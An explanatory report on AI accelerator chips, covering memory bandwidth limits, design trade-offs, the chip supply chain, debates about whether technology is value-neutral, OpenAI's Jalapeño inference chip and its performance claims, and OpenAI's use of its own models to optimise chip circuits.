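# Building chips for artificial general intelligence: who decides what the hardware is for, and what risks follow

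## What an AI chip is and who decides how it is made

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does the arithmetic of artificial-intelligence models much faster than an ordinary processor can. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on many thousands of them, in data centres that a small number of companies own or rent. Several of these companies say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. There is no agreed test for AGI, but the goal still shapes the hardware. Laboratories commission processors to suit their own models, and chipmakers release a new generation about once a year. Governments decide which countries may buy the chips, and most of the people affected by all these decisions have no part in making them.

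Most accelerators are graphics processors, or GPUs. Nvidia and its rivals first sold them for video games, which require the same calculation for millions of points on a screen at once. AI models turned out to need much the same kind of work. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put GPUs at roughly 80% of accelerator revenue and cite a projection that Nvidia alone will hold 70–75% of the market through the decade.

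### What the chip does

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and running the finished model is called inference. Both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices), which takes billions of small multiplications and additions that rarely depend on one another. A general-purpose processor, or CPU, runs varied instructions on dozens of cores, while an accelerator has thousands of simple units that do the same calculation on different numbers at once.

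Getting the numbers to those units is harder than doing the sums. Patel and Singh put the energy cost of one read from memory outside the chip at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on it. How much this hurts depends on what the model is doing. When it reads a user's question, it handles all the words together and the units stay busy. When it writes the answer, it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip must fetch the weights from memory again. Engineers estimate the resulting speed with a simple bound, the roofline model:

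$$\text{speed} = \min(P,\; B \times I)$$

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic in operations per second, B is the number of bytes it can read from memory per second, and I is the number of operations the task performs on each byte. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 GPU, has a peak of about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and its memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second. A task must therefore perform almost 300 operations per byte to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 8 billion weights that fill 16 billion bytes. To write one token for one user, the chip does one multiplication and one addition for each two-byte weight, so I is 1. The H100 then works at about a third of one per cent of its peak and can write at most about 210 tokens per second.

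Operators partly avoid this by serving many users together, so that the chip can use one reading of the weights for all of them. But each conversation also has its own running store, called the key-value cache, which the chip has to re-read too. For Llama 3 70B, the cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes after 4,000 tokens and would take up about 43 gigabytes after 128,000.

### What each design choice makes cheap

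Number format is the easiest design choice to see in the arithmetic above. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 shrinks the small Llama to 8 billion bytes and doubles the ceiling to about 420 tokens a second. The arithmetic circuits also get smaller and use less energy. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips go down to 4 bits. The drawback is lost accuracy. In models beyond about 6.7 billion weights, a few of the intermediate values run to around a hundred times the typical size, and simple 8-bit rounding spoils the result unless engineers handle those values separately. Short formats therefore favour those who run finished models in bulk, and do little for scientific work that needs long, exact numbers. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) also notes that more efficient arithmetic leaves memory as the limit.

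Makers of large accelerators mostly use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of this memory instead of 80, running at 4.8 trillion bytes per second, an upgrade aimed at customers who want to generate text quickly. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, calculate that the price of high-bandwidth memory per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while the price of an ordinary type of memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. Two start-ups, Groq and Cerebras, tried to avoid high-bandwidth memory by putting all the memory on the processor itself. A Groq chip reads at about 80 trillion bytes per second but holds only some 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion weights needs around 576 chips. Ma and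 Patterson, who work at Google, report that both companies later had to add external memory.

The largest models do not fit on one chip, so the links between chips (the interconnect) determine how well many chips work as one machine. Google connects up to 9,216 of its Ironwood chips this way. Designers used to build these links to carry large volumes of data, because training moves data in large blocks. Generating text instead sends many small messages, so the delay on each message matters more than the volume. A good interconnect makes the largest models affordable for an owner of thousands of chips but does not help someone who needs only one.

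Chip designers also choose how specialised to make a chip. A GPU can be programmed for many tasks. A custom chip, or ASIC, gives up some of that range to run a narrow set of operations faster and more cheaply, usually for one customer. It is worth building when the workload is large and does not change. A chip's speed in practice depends on its software. Patel and Singh describe a benchmark in which AMD's MI300X, which has faster specifications than Nvidia's H100, reached less than half its advertised speed because its software was immature. Nvidia's software has had many more years of use, and switching away from it is costly.

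Specialisation also affects people who never buy the chip, because it influences which research ideas succeed. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) used the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available machines, whether or not it is the better idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the point to today's chips, which favour the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Possible rivals are at a disadvantage, such as text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it. Ma and Patterson's analysis gives this some support, because it finds that diffusion mainly needs more arithmetic, whereas ordinary text generation needs more memory and faster links. A company that gives up arithmetic for memory in its next chip is betting that models will go on writing one token at a time. If enough companies make that bet, it becomes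 harder for anyone to show that it was wrong.

### From idea to data centre

No single person makes all these choices. Arm's AGI CPU, announced on 24 March 2026, is a useful example because the company named many of those involved. Arm is a British firm best known for designing the cores that other companies build into their chips (SiliconANGLE, *Arm launches 136-core AGI CPU for data centers*, 2026). The AGI CPU is the first production chip it sells as its own. It is not an accelerator, but the same kinds of participants decide how an accelerator is made.

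A customer as large as Meta first decides what a chip is for and roughly what it may cost to run. According to Arm (2026), Meta was the lead partner and co-developer of Arm's processor, and wanted it to work beside Meta's own accelerators. Arm, the designer, turned those requirements into a 300-watt circuit with 136 cores, one for each thread of a program. For an accelerator, the number formats, memory, links and degree of specialisation are chosen at this design stage.

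The designer doesn't control all of this. High-bandwidth memory comes from three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, and the designer has to work with the stacks they can make. Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency as saying that a shortage began in 2025 and should last until at least the end of 2027, so a memory maker's decision about whom to supply can matter as much as anything in the circuit.

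When the design is complete, the company sends it to be manufactured, a step engineers call tape-out. The factory is usually a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. TSMC of Taiwan, for example, makes chips for Arm on its 3-nanometre process. Changing the circuit after tape-out requires paying for another round of manufacture, but firmware, the low-level software that ships with the chip, can still change how it behaves. The foundry depends on its equipment makers, above all ASML of the Netherlands, the only seller of the machines that print the finest patterns. Governments have influence over several of these steps because they license exports of both the machines and the finished accelerators.

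Server builders such as Lenovo and Supermicro then put the chips into racks, and the buyers decide what to run on them. Arm's buyers include OpenAI, Cloudflare and SAP. Arm's press release lists more than fifty supporting organisations, nearly all of them companies, but it would be unlikely to include objectors, so their absence proves little. Of all the parties in this chain, only the state answers to voters, and only to those in its own country.

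### Three things "AGI-oriented" can mean

Arm uses "AGI" as a label for its AGI CPU, and could have sold the same chip under another name. In *Announcing Arm AGI CPU*, Awad writes that a CPU in an AI data centre manages the accelerators, schedules tasks, moves data, and now also coordinates large numbers of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Arm estimates that a rack of its chips does more than twice the work of a rack of rival x86 chips, and that buyers could save up to $10 billion per gigawatt of data centre. Neither the release nor the blog post defines AGI or explains what about the chip would bring it closer.

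A second sense is architectural. *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture* (2019), a *Nature* paper by researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing and elsewhere, describes two broad routes to AGI, one from computer science and one from neuroscience, which relied on incompatible hardware. The Tianjic chip runs both the artificial neural networks of mainstream AI and models closer to the workings of the brain. In a demonstration, one chip controlled a riderless bicycle, simultaneously detecting and following objects, obeying voice commands, avoiding obstacles and keeping the bicycle upright. The researchers hoped that a more general platform would stimulate work on AGI. The demonstration is good evidence that one chip can run different kinds of programs together, but it provides hardly any evidence about general intelligence.

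Another sense rests on the developer's stated aim. OpenAI, whose charter commits it to AGI that benefits all of humanity, has commissioned an accelerator designed around its own models. This sense matters most for ethics because an aim can influence every decision made before anyone uses the chip, including which workloads it runs efficiently, how much memory it has and which customers are served first. A label affects the buyer's impression at most. An architecture like Tianjic's could matter a great deal one day, but its effects depend on someone with money adopting it. Companies announce aims to investors as well as to engineers, so a stated aim also deserves some suspicion. Evidence for it would be a choice about the hardware, or about who gets it, that would have gone differently without the aim.

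### Dual use, and designs that take sides

Export law calls an item dual use if it has both civilian and military applications, and many writers now extend the term to repressive uses such as mass surveillance. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry on satellite navigation, which began with nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. Accelerators are an extreme case, because the same chip, without modification, can translate a letter or search camera footage for a face. The term describes what a chip can do, but not which uses its designers had in mind or made efficient.

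Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) is the best-known statement of the idea that a technology's design can favour some groups over others. Historians dispute its most famous example, a set of low bridges on Long Island that he says the planner Robert Moses built to keep buses, and so poor and Black passengers, away from the beaches. His account of the mechanical tomato harvester is more useful here because nobody intended any harm. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picked a row in a single pass and saved about five to seven dollars a ton. It cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had gone. AI accelerators also somewhat favour large buyers, because each costs $25,000 or more and they pay off when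 used in thousands.

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined a computer system as biased only if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly. The bias may come from attitudes that people held before the design, from technical limits, or from a change in use that the designers did not foresee. Hardware that runs text diffusion slowly puts some researchers at a disadvantage, but that alone is not unfair, so it does not make the hardware biased under this definition.

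The opposing view is that a tool is neutral and only its use carries moral weight. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends this view at length. According to Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Pitt asks us to find the value in the blueprint of one of Moses's bridges. All we find is a number for the height, much like the number for the depth of the roadbed. On this view, values belong to people because they move people to act.

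Miller replies that a value can be present although few notice it, as with the bars on a city bench that stop homeless people from lying down. By his test, an object embodies a value if some function is laden with that value, the function needs certain physical features, and there is no other reasonable justification for including them. Heyndels thinks part of Miller's reply to Pitt fails, but reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that nobody can describe an artifact properly without saying what it is for, and that its purpose can be investigated. Few people defend Pitt's literal version. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) draws out a milder challenge that is harder to answer, which requires critics to show that the design itself gives good reason to expect the effect.

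By Miller's test, fast memory and short number formats do not embody the pursuit of AGI, because cheaper text generation is enough to justify them. A lock that blocks one use passes the test easily, since nobody adds one for speed. But Miller offers the test only as a sufficient condition, so a design can fail it and still embody a value. The tomato harvester would also fail, as every part was there to pick tomatoes, yet it changed who could afford to farm by changing what things cost. Most design choices in accelerators work in the same way. On the neutrality view, blame lies in individual uses, so the view helps least with harm that comes through prices.

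Heyndels points out that it is also convenient for developers, who can use it to disclaim responsibility. The opposite error is to blame the hardware for what a government or a buyer chose to do with it. Four questions help to separate the two in each of the eight cases that follow.

1. Who decided? The chain above has at least six kinds of decider, and the company whose name is on the chip may not be the one that settled the point in dispute.
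2. What use did they assume? The answer may lie in a design document or a sales contract, or only in what the chip does cheaply.
3. Who carried risk without a say? Customers can refuse to buy. People whom a camera system watches, or researchers who cannot get hardware for a different idea, have no such choice.
4. How reversible was the choice? Winner observed that the freedom to choose is greatest when a technology is new, and shrinks as money, equipment and habit settle around it. For a chip, tape-out is one such point, but a firmware setting may be open to change for years afterwards, while a contract like that between Arm and Meta, who have committed themselves to several generations, can outlast the silicon.

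## OpenAI's Jalapeño: a chip designed around one company's models

Jalapeño is an accelerator that OpenAI designed for inference rather than training. Its partner is Broadcom, an American company that turns customers' chip designs into products and makes network equipment. They announced the partnership on 13 October 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), Broadcom was to install racks of OpenAI's accelerators, drawing 10 gigawatts of power in total, from the second half of 2026 until the end of 2029. The companies had signed a term sheet, which sets out a deal's main terms and usually comes before a binding contract. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, linked the collaboration to the pursuit of AGI.

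By then the engineers had almost finished the design. They sent it to the factory in November 2025 and had working samples in May 2026. OpenAI showed the chip to the public on 24 June and explained how it works on 25 August at Hot Chips, a yearly conference for chip designers.

### Nine months or sixteen

In June, OpenAI (2026) said the chip took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, and that it believed no high-performance custom chip had ever come together faster. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months. Both counts end in November 2025. The nine months begin in February 2025, when, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), engineers started writing the code that describes the circuits. The 16 months begin in the middle of 2024, when OpenAI was hiring the team. Between those two starting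 dates, the team had to decide what kind of chip to build. A slide from the Hot Chips talk, reproduced in ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), dates the architecture concept to late 2024. OpenAI's figure therefore omits the months in which people decided what the chip was for, and measures only how fast the team carried out the plan.

Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives one and a half to two years as the usual time for designing a custom chip from scratch. OpenAI took about half that time if the range starts with writing the circuit code, but saved only a few months if it starts with hiring. OpenAI later said that part of the speed came from its own models, which suggested smaller circuits for the arithmetic units. Broadcom also tends to reuse finished circuits across customers' chips, but Richard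 Ho, who runs OpenAI's hardware team, said at Hot Chips that most of the code for Jalapeño's main die was new.

Deployment has gone more slowly than design. In June, Tan spoke of gigawatt-scale data centres with Microsoft and other partners beginning in 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*, Broadcom reportedly wanted Microsoft to guarantee that it would buy 40% of the chips. By August, OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to grow through 2027, with most of the output late in the year. CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*, from 1 December, carries a Reuters summary of a report on negotiations under which OpenAI may put about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño into a data centre leased from SB Energy, a company backed by the Japanese investor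 SoftBank. Reuters could not verify the report.

Shan and colleagues estimate that 128 chips and the computers that control them use roughly 160 kilowatts. At that rate, 300 megawatts would run about 240,000 chips and 10 gigawatts about eight million, not counting the power needed for cooling.

### What the chip speeds up, and what it leaves out

OpenAI's engineers designed Jalapeño for three kinds of work: reading prompts, which strains the arithmetic units; writing answers, which strains the memory; and speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, a small model quickly drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which avoids many slow reads of the large model's weights. Drafting needs little arithmetic and little memory but very short delays.

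OpenAI chose one chip for every kind of work. An operator could instead buy a different chip for each kind, and Nvidia has tried a version of this. But the mix of work changes with conversation length, model and time of day, so an operator with separate pools of chips will often have idle chips in one pool while requests queue for the other. The key-value cache of every conversation also has to move between pools, which takes time and power.

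Jalapeño has 216 gigabytes of the newest high-bandwidth memory and reads 15.4 trillion bytes per second, more than four times as many as the H100. A model with a trillion weights, at 4 bits each, fills about half a trillion bytes, so a rack of 128 chips could in theory read all of it more than 2,000 times a second. The fastest speed OpenAI reported for a single user on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model of about that size, was 694 tokens per second, so bandwidth alone clearly does not set the speed. OpenAI attributes this to arithmetic units spending much of their time waiting while data crosses the chip, competes with other traffic or pauses until other units catch up.

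Most of the design is meant to shorten those waits. Engineers divided the chip into 64 slices, each with its own share of the memory, so that software can keep weights and cache next to the units that use them. A dedicated network inside the chip handles the few kinds of exchange between slices that language models make constantly. Ethernet links connect 128 chips in a rack at 600 billion bytes per second each, and up to 2,048 chips across 16 racks at a third of that speed.

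The space and power for this came partly from Jalapeño's second, general-purpose network, which carries all other traffic and which OpenAI's engineers called more "anemic" than in a normal chip. A program that moves data in irregular ways will probably run slowly on it. The designers also dropped compatibility with older software, whereas Nvidia maintains that compatibility from one generation to the next. Jalapeño's peak arithmetic speed is 13.4 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers but only about a quarter of that on 8-bit numbers.

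That last choice largely explains why OpenAI does not plan to train models on it. Training repeatedly changes each weight by tiny amounts, and rounding to 4 bits would wipe out many of the changes. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* gives another reason. Judging from OpenAI's patents, the arithmetic units hold the weights in place while the data streams past them. This saves energy when a company uses the same weights billions of times, but in training the weights change at every step. The chip also has some units for 32-bit numbers, so it could perhaps train a small model. To train large ones, OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others.

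People have disagreed about whether Jalapeño is specific to OpenAI. Shan and colleagues say it is not, and describe it as a general chip for inference. OpenAI's staff ran the video game *Doom* on it as a demonstration. OpenAI says the design drew on its plans for future models and on the systems behind ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but that it also wanted the chip to run any company's language models.

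The link to AGI is weaker. OpenAI and Broadcom mention AGI in their announcements, but cheaper and faster service for paying customers would justify every feature they have disclosed. The most likely exception is the network for 2,048 chips, which Shan and colleagues think leaves room for models of 10 to 20 trillion weights, but a company with purely commercial plans might have built it too.

### The performance claims

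OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with two Nvidia Blackwell systems, the GB200 and the GB300, on three open models. Each test used a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. "Work" here includes both tokens read and tokens written.

| Model | Nvidia system | Peak work per watt, Jalapeño against Nvidia | Time to finish a request | Fastest output for one user (tokens per second) |
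|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1.03 s against 1.80 s | 1,459 against 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 1.65 s against 5.99 s | 700 against 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 1.56 s against 5.31 s | 694 against 182 |

OpenAI divided each result by the chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. Without that division, one Jalapeño at its peak does about 83% as much as one GB300 on DeepSeek R1 and 77% as much on Kimi K2.5. Performance per watt is a reasonable measure for OpenAI if, as Shan and colleagues write, the company can get money and floor space more easily than electricity. A laboratory with only a few chips would care more about performance per chip.

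OpenAI also published a much larger figure, 104 times more work per kilowatt on DeepSeek R1. It applies at the highest speed per user that Nvidia's GB300 can reach, where the GB300 serves very few people at once and wastes most of its capacity. The figure is correct at that speed but misleading as an overall comparison.

Jalapeño ran the test without speculative decoding, which its engineers expect to make answers arrive three to five times faster. When they let only the GB300 use it, on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's lead in work per watt fell from 1.7 times to about 1.5 times. But comparing Jalapeño with the GB300 favored OpenAI, because Nvidia was already shipping Rubin, a newer generation with the same kind of memory as Jalapeño, while OpenAI had only engineering samples. Shan and colleagues think Rubin is the fairer comparison. They estimate that Jalapeño still produces more tokens per megawatt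 than the best public Rubin results, and about the same number per dollar.

The evidence for the chip's performance is only partly independent. SemiAnalysis, which owns the InferenceX benchmark, watched runs in OpenAI's laboratory at OpenAI's invitation and confirmed that the models answered school mathematics problems as accurately as they did on Nvidia's chips. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and SemiAnalysis did not run its full suite. There are also no results yet from AgentX, SemiAnalysis's benchmark of long, many-turn exchanges, which most closely matches the interactive agents OpenAI says it built the chip for. OpenAI reports a wider advantage on its own most advanced models but gives no figures from those internal tests.

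### What the design takes for granted, and the cost of changing it

Some of Jalapeño's assumptions would be easy to abandon. Each new family of models needs new low-level programs, called kernels, which engineers used to spend a long time writing. With Codex writing much of the code, the team took two months to get three open models running fast, none of them part of the chip's original production plan. An operator could also divide the chips into separate pools for reading and writing, since that is largely a matter of software.

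Tape-out fixed the balance between arithmetic, memory and links, along with the preference for 4-bit numbers. A later revision of the same chip, already in manufacture in August, improves performance per watt by roughly 25% but keeps the basic plan. OpenAI would have to wait for a new generation to change that plan. The second is well advanced and the third is in preparation, so the wait may be short, but each new generation may need its kernels tuned again.

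The assumption about transformers lies somewhere between the two. Jalapeño's units are programmable, so it can run other kinds of models, but much of its advantage comes from keeping a key-value cache close by and from handling a small, known set of exchanges quickly. A future model without such a cache, or with unpredictable data movements, would gain little from either. All three of OpenAI's test models are transformers that generate one token at a time, so the tests show that the chip is flexible within that family but not how it would perform outside it.

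Central serving is probably the hardest assumption to undo. A rack of Jalapeño chips needs more power than dozens of homes, so it can't go in an ordinary office, let alone a phone. In USC Viterbi's interview *AI as 'Green Field' of Opportunity* (2025), Ho agreed that running models on people's own devices would improve privacy, confidentiality and response times. But he said the largest models need more computing power and battery than a device can hold, so the heavy work has to go back to the cloud. That is a fair description of today's models, but each new data center makes central serving more permanent. According to the report about SB Energy, lenders were discussing interest rates in the high teens on billions of dollars. A company with debts like that needs tenants for years, even if phones become able to run large models in the meantime.

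### The hardware lottery

Jalapeño is not the only chip of its kind, so the assumptions behind its design matter beyond OpenAI. Hooker's 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery" explains why, roughly as follows.

1. A research idea succeeds only if several things go right together. One of them is a machine, with suitable software, that runs the idea fast enough to show results.
2. Companies pay for new hardware where they expect steady commercial use. Hooker cites estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million, takes two to three years, and pays for itself only if the use lasts more than three years.
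3. The machines of any given moment therefore suit ideas that were already succeeding some years before. Researchers mostly take the machines as given, and an idea that runs badly on them looks like a bad idea.
4. Specialised chips widen the gap, because they speed up the favoured calculations and do little for the rest.

It follows that ideas succeed partly because they suit the available hardware, and that an idea's failure proves less than it seems to. The argument's weakness is that nobody can rerun history on different hardware to test it, as Hooker acknowledges.

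Neural networks are her best example. Researchers had the standard method for training them by the 1960s, and reinvented it twice, but most of the field did not take deep networks seriously until about 2012. The ordinary processors of the time fetched data through a single narrow channel and could not do enough matrix arithmetic. Companies that built special machines in the 1980s mostly designed them for a rival approach, programming computers with logical rules, and several ran out of money. Then researchers turned to GPUs. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

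This strongly supports the first and third premises, although large collections of labelled images, which also appeared in those years, contributed too. Neural networks succeeded partly because people could buy a cheap, programmable chip and use it for a purpose its makers had not imagined, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with Jalapeño.

Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, is closer to Jalapeño, and both belong to the same broad family of designs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026) traces the TPU back more than a decade, to an effort to speed up Google's search engine. It then proved useful for AI work in general, so designing it for one company's needs did not limit it to one product. Ho worked on the TPU before joining OpenAI.

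Against this, Hooker cites a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard about capsule networks, then a new kind of image-recognition model. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, whose makers had tuned them for large matrix multiplications. This confirms the fourth premise, that unusual ideas are at a disadvantage, but it does not show that the disadvantage changed the outcome. Capsule networks never became a leading method, either because the hardware held them back or because they were not much better than the alternatives. Jalapeño's designers seem to have learned something from the TPU, because their chip handles small and awkwardly shaped matrices with less waste, which would help some unusual models.

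There is little evidence that hardware has held back today's rivals to the transformer. *Beyond Moore's Law* warns about text diffusion but includes no experiment showing that hardware has held it back. Jalapeño might even run text diffusion well, since the method mainly needs arithmetic and the chip has plenty of capacity for it, but OpenAI has published no such test. Hooker also suspected in 2020 that returns from ever larger networks were shrinking, but language models have since improved enormously by getting larger. This weakens her suggestion that a different approach might soon be necessary. It doesn't undermine her four premises, because they would hold whether or not the winning idea was the best one, which also makes them difficult to refute.

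### Three replies

The best reply from defenders of specialised chips is that AI can help program them. OpenAI reports that AI-written kernels for parts of GPT-OSS ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than versions by human experts. If an AI model can write fast code for an unfamiliar design in days, unusual ideas should be at less of a disadvantage. This is a real change since 2020, when Hooker described such coding as slow and painful. Good code can bring a program closer to the limits of the circuits, but it cannot add memory or a stronger network, and it helps only those who have the chip.

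A second reply is that markets fund rival designs. Google and Amazon make their own chips, and Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, confirmed in August that it was looking into doing so. OpenAI itself buys from several other suppliers. Researchers can influence the market too: *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper about research in the era of large language models, recommends writing algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, so that chipmakers see a demand for it. But most of the rival chips compete to run the same transformers at lower cost. Hooker was concerned with hardware that has no immediate commercial value, such as chips that imitate the brain or compute with light. She concluded that it needs steady public money as well as private investment, and more competition in transformer chips does not provide that funding.

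The third reply, that efficient chips save money and energy, is half right. A chip that does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt needs a third to nearly a half less energy for the same work. Total energy use falls only if the amount of work grows by less than efficiency does, and OpenAI is counting on it growing by more. Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that efficiency will expand use, and calls this the Jevons paradox, in which people consume more of a resource when using it becomes cheaper. A company with a fixed supply of power will use all of it anyway. In the interview, Ho defended the energy use more directly, saying he expects AI to raise economic output and thinks that is worth the energy. People can reasonably accept that argument, but it does not show that consumption will fall.

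### Who had a say

OpenAI decided what Jalapeño is for. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) credits OpenAI with the core design and Broadcom with expertise in connectivity and other areas. Celestica, a manufacturer, worked on the boards and racks. Microsoft may have had some influence as a buyer, if the report about its guarantee is right. OpenAI's researchers also influenced the design through Ho's team. The company's users, more than 800 million a week in October 2025, affected the design only in that engineers studied how the services run.

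Companies often design chips for their own needs, and they may do so without asking the public. The objection is that other people bear the consequences. Researchers with different ideas have to work in a field where the largest buyers fund hardware for one kind of model. People who live near the data centres share a power grid with them, although Friar says that OpenAI's site in Georgia will pay its own energy and infrastructure costs and undergo a yearly public audit. Customers who would rather keep their data on their own machines will find the central service cheaper and faster.

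OpenAI describes democratising AI as making advanced models available, dependable and affordable enough for more people to use every day. If Jalapeño performs as promised and competition pushes prices down, many people will benefit from faster and cheaper answers. But OpenAI has no obligation to pass on the savings, and it tells both investors and customers that it expects revenue to grow faster than the cost of providing its services.

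A student with a new kind of model can pay for ChatGPT but cannot test the model on Jalapeño. Asked about selling the chip, Ho told Axios, in *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, that OpenAI needs so many itself that "we can't imagine when we would be able to". OpenAI has published some of the programming tools, which work on Nvidia's chips too, and it could also rent a small share of Jalapeño time to outside researchers. That would leave OpenAI with less capacity, but it would do more to answer Hooker's objection than lowering the price of ChatGPT.

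## AI models that redesign the chips they run on

OpenAI's engineers began using the company's own models on Jalapeño's circuits in early 2025. They started with o3-mini, a small model that was then new, and switched to stronger models as they came out. In a November 2026 report, OpenAI explained what the models had changed and described a newer project in which the models rewrite circuits for AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. A model that improves the chips it runs on becomes cheaper to run, and can then do more of the work on the next chip. Some people see this as the start of a loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Whether they are right depends on how large the improvements are and how soon they reach working chips.

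### How a model shrinks a circuit

Long before a chip is manufactured, engineers describe it in code called RTL (register-transfer level), which sets out what the circuit stores and calculates at each tick of its clock. Software then converts the code into standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits for single logical operations. Two versions of the code can give identical answers but need very different numbers of cells, so engineers work hard to rewrite it. They judge the result by power, performance and area (PPA).

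OpenAI's models did the same kind of rewriting. They tried other ways of building an adder, let several operations share hardware, and moved work between pipeline stages, the steps into which designers divide a long calculation. One redesigned multiplier used about 15% less cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. The team estimates that together, these changes cut cell area by about 13% in Jalapeño's vector unit, which handles general parallel calculations, and by 10% in the matrix unit, which does the large multiplications.

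OpenAI says that tests on the manufactured chips confirmed that the changes work. That is good evidence, but the size of the saving is an estimate, because nobody built a Jalapeño without the changes for comparison. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that the percentages apply to single blocks of logic, not the whole chip. If the two units filled half of the chip, for example, it would shrink by only 5 or 6%. Smaller arithmetic units also do little to speed up the slowest part of a chatbot's work, fetching weights from memory, unless the designers use the freed space to help with that.

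The AMD result is more impressive because OpenAI's engineers started from circuits that AMD had already optimised heavily. On parts of AMD's flagship GPU design, the model found PPA improvements of up to 14%, which OpenAI describes as about a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacture and is keeping others for later versions. AMD also confirmed gains of less than 10% on important blocks of its next flagship CPU.

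The model used tools from Synopsys, one of the two largest makers of chip-design software, to check that each rewritten block behaved like the original. Simulation alone could not establish this, because a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion per second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Engineers therefore use formal verification, in which software proves mathematically that two circuits give the same output for every input. OpenAI does not say which of its checks were formal proofs.

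OpenAI left out several other details needed to judge the result. PPA combines three measurements, and OpenAI gives no formula for combining them. If it multiplied them, an improvement of about 4.5% in each would give a total of about 14%. "Up to" also means that 14% is the best result, and OpenAI gives no average. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* notes that OpenAI did not disclose which models it used or whether it had adapted them for the task. OpenAI also did not publish how many of the models' proposals failed, or how many hours engineers spent sorting the good ones from the bad.

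Outside observers mostly accept that AI speeds up chip design. SemiAnalysis agreed in August, but attributed Jalapeño's quick development partly to OpenAI's money and strong team. Ho told Tom's Hardware's *This is how AI should be used* that the models had not replaced any engineers and that a smaller team could now do more.

### Testing models on two small processors

Production chip designs are secret, so OpenAI also tested its models on two open-source processor cores that anyone can inspect. PicoRV32 is a compact core for reprogrammable chips, and Ibex is the processor inside OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip. Both use RISC-V, a set of basic processor instructions that anyone may use without paying a licence fee. Both are complete processors, though tiny compared with a GPU.

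In one task, the model received a core's existing code and had to increase its throughput, the number of instructions it completes per second. A change can help in one way and hurt in another, for instance by finishing an instruction in fewer clock cycles while making every cycle longer. The score therefore combined the two:

$$\text{score} = \frac{f_{\max} \times (\text{IPC}_1 \times \text{IPC}_2 \times \dots \times \text{IPC}_n)^{1/n}}{\text{best throughput seen on that core}}$$

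Here f is the highest clock speed, which OpenAI estimated with the open-source tool Yosys, and each IPC is the number of instructions the core completes per cycle on one of n test programs. The models could not see those programs, which made it harder to tune a design to them. A design scored zero if it gave wrong outputs in simulation or took up more than 16 times the area of the original core.

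In the other task, the model received written requirements and templates showing how the core connects to the rest of the system, and designed the inside of the core itself. All five models OpenAI tested scored higher on this task than on improving the existing code. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, had the highest average score on both cores when each run had a budget of about 112,000 tokens. OpenAI scored 9,881 runs across both tasks, both cores and all budgets.

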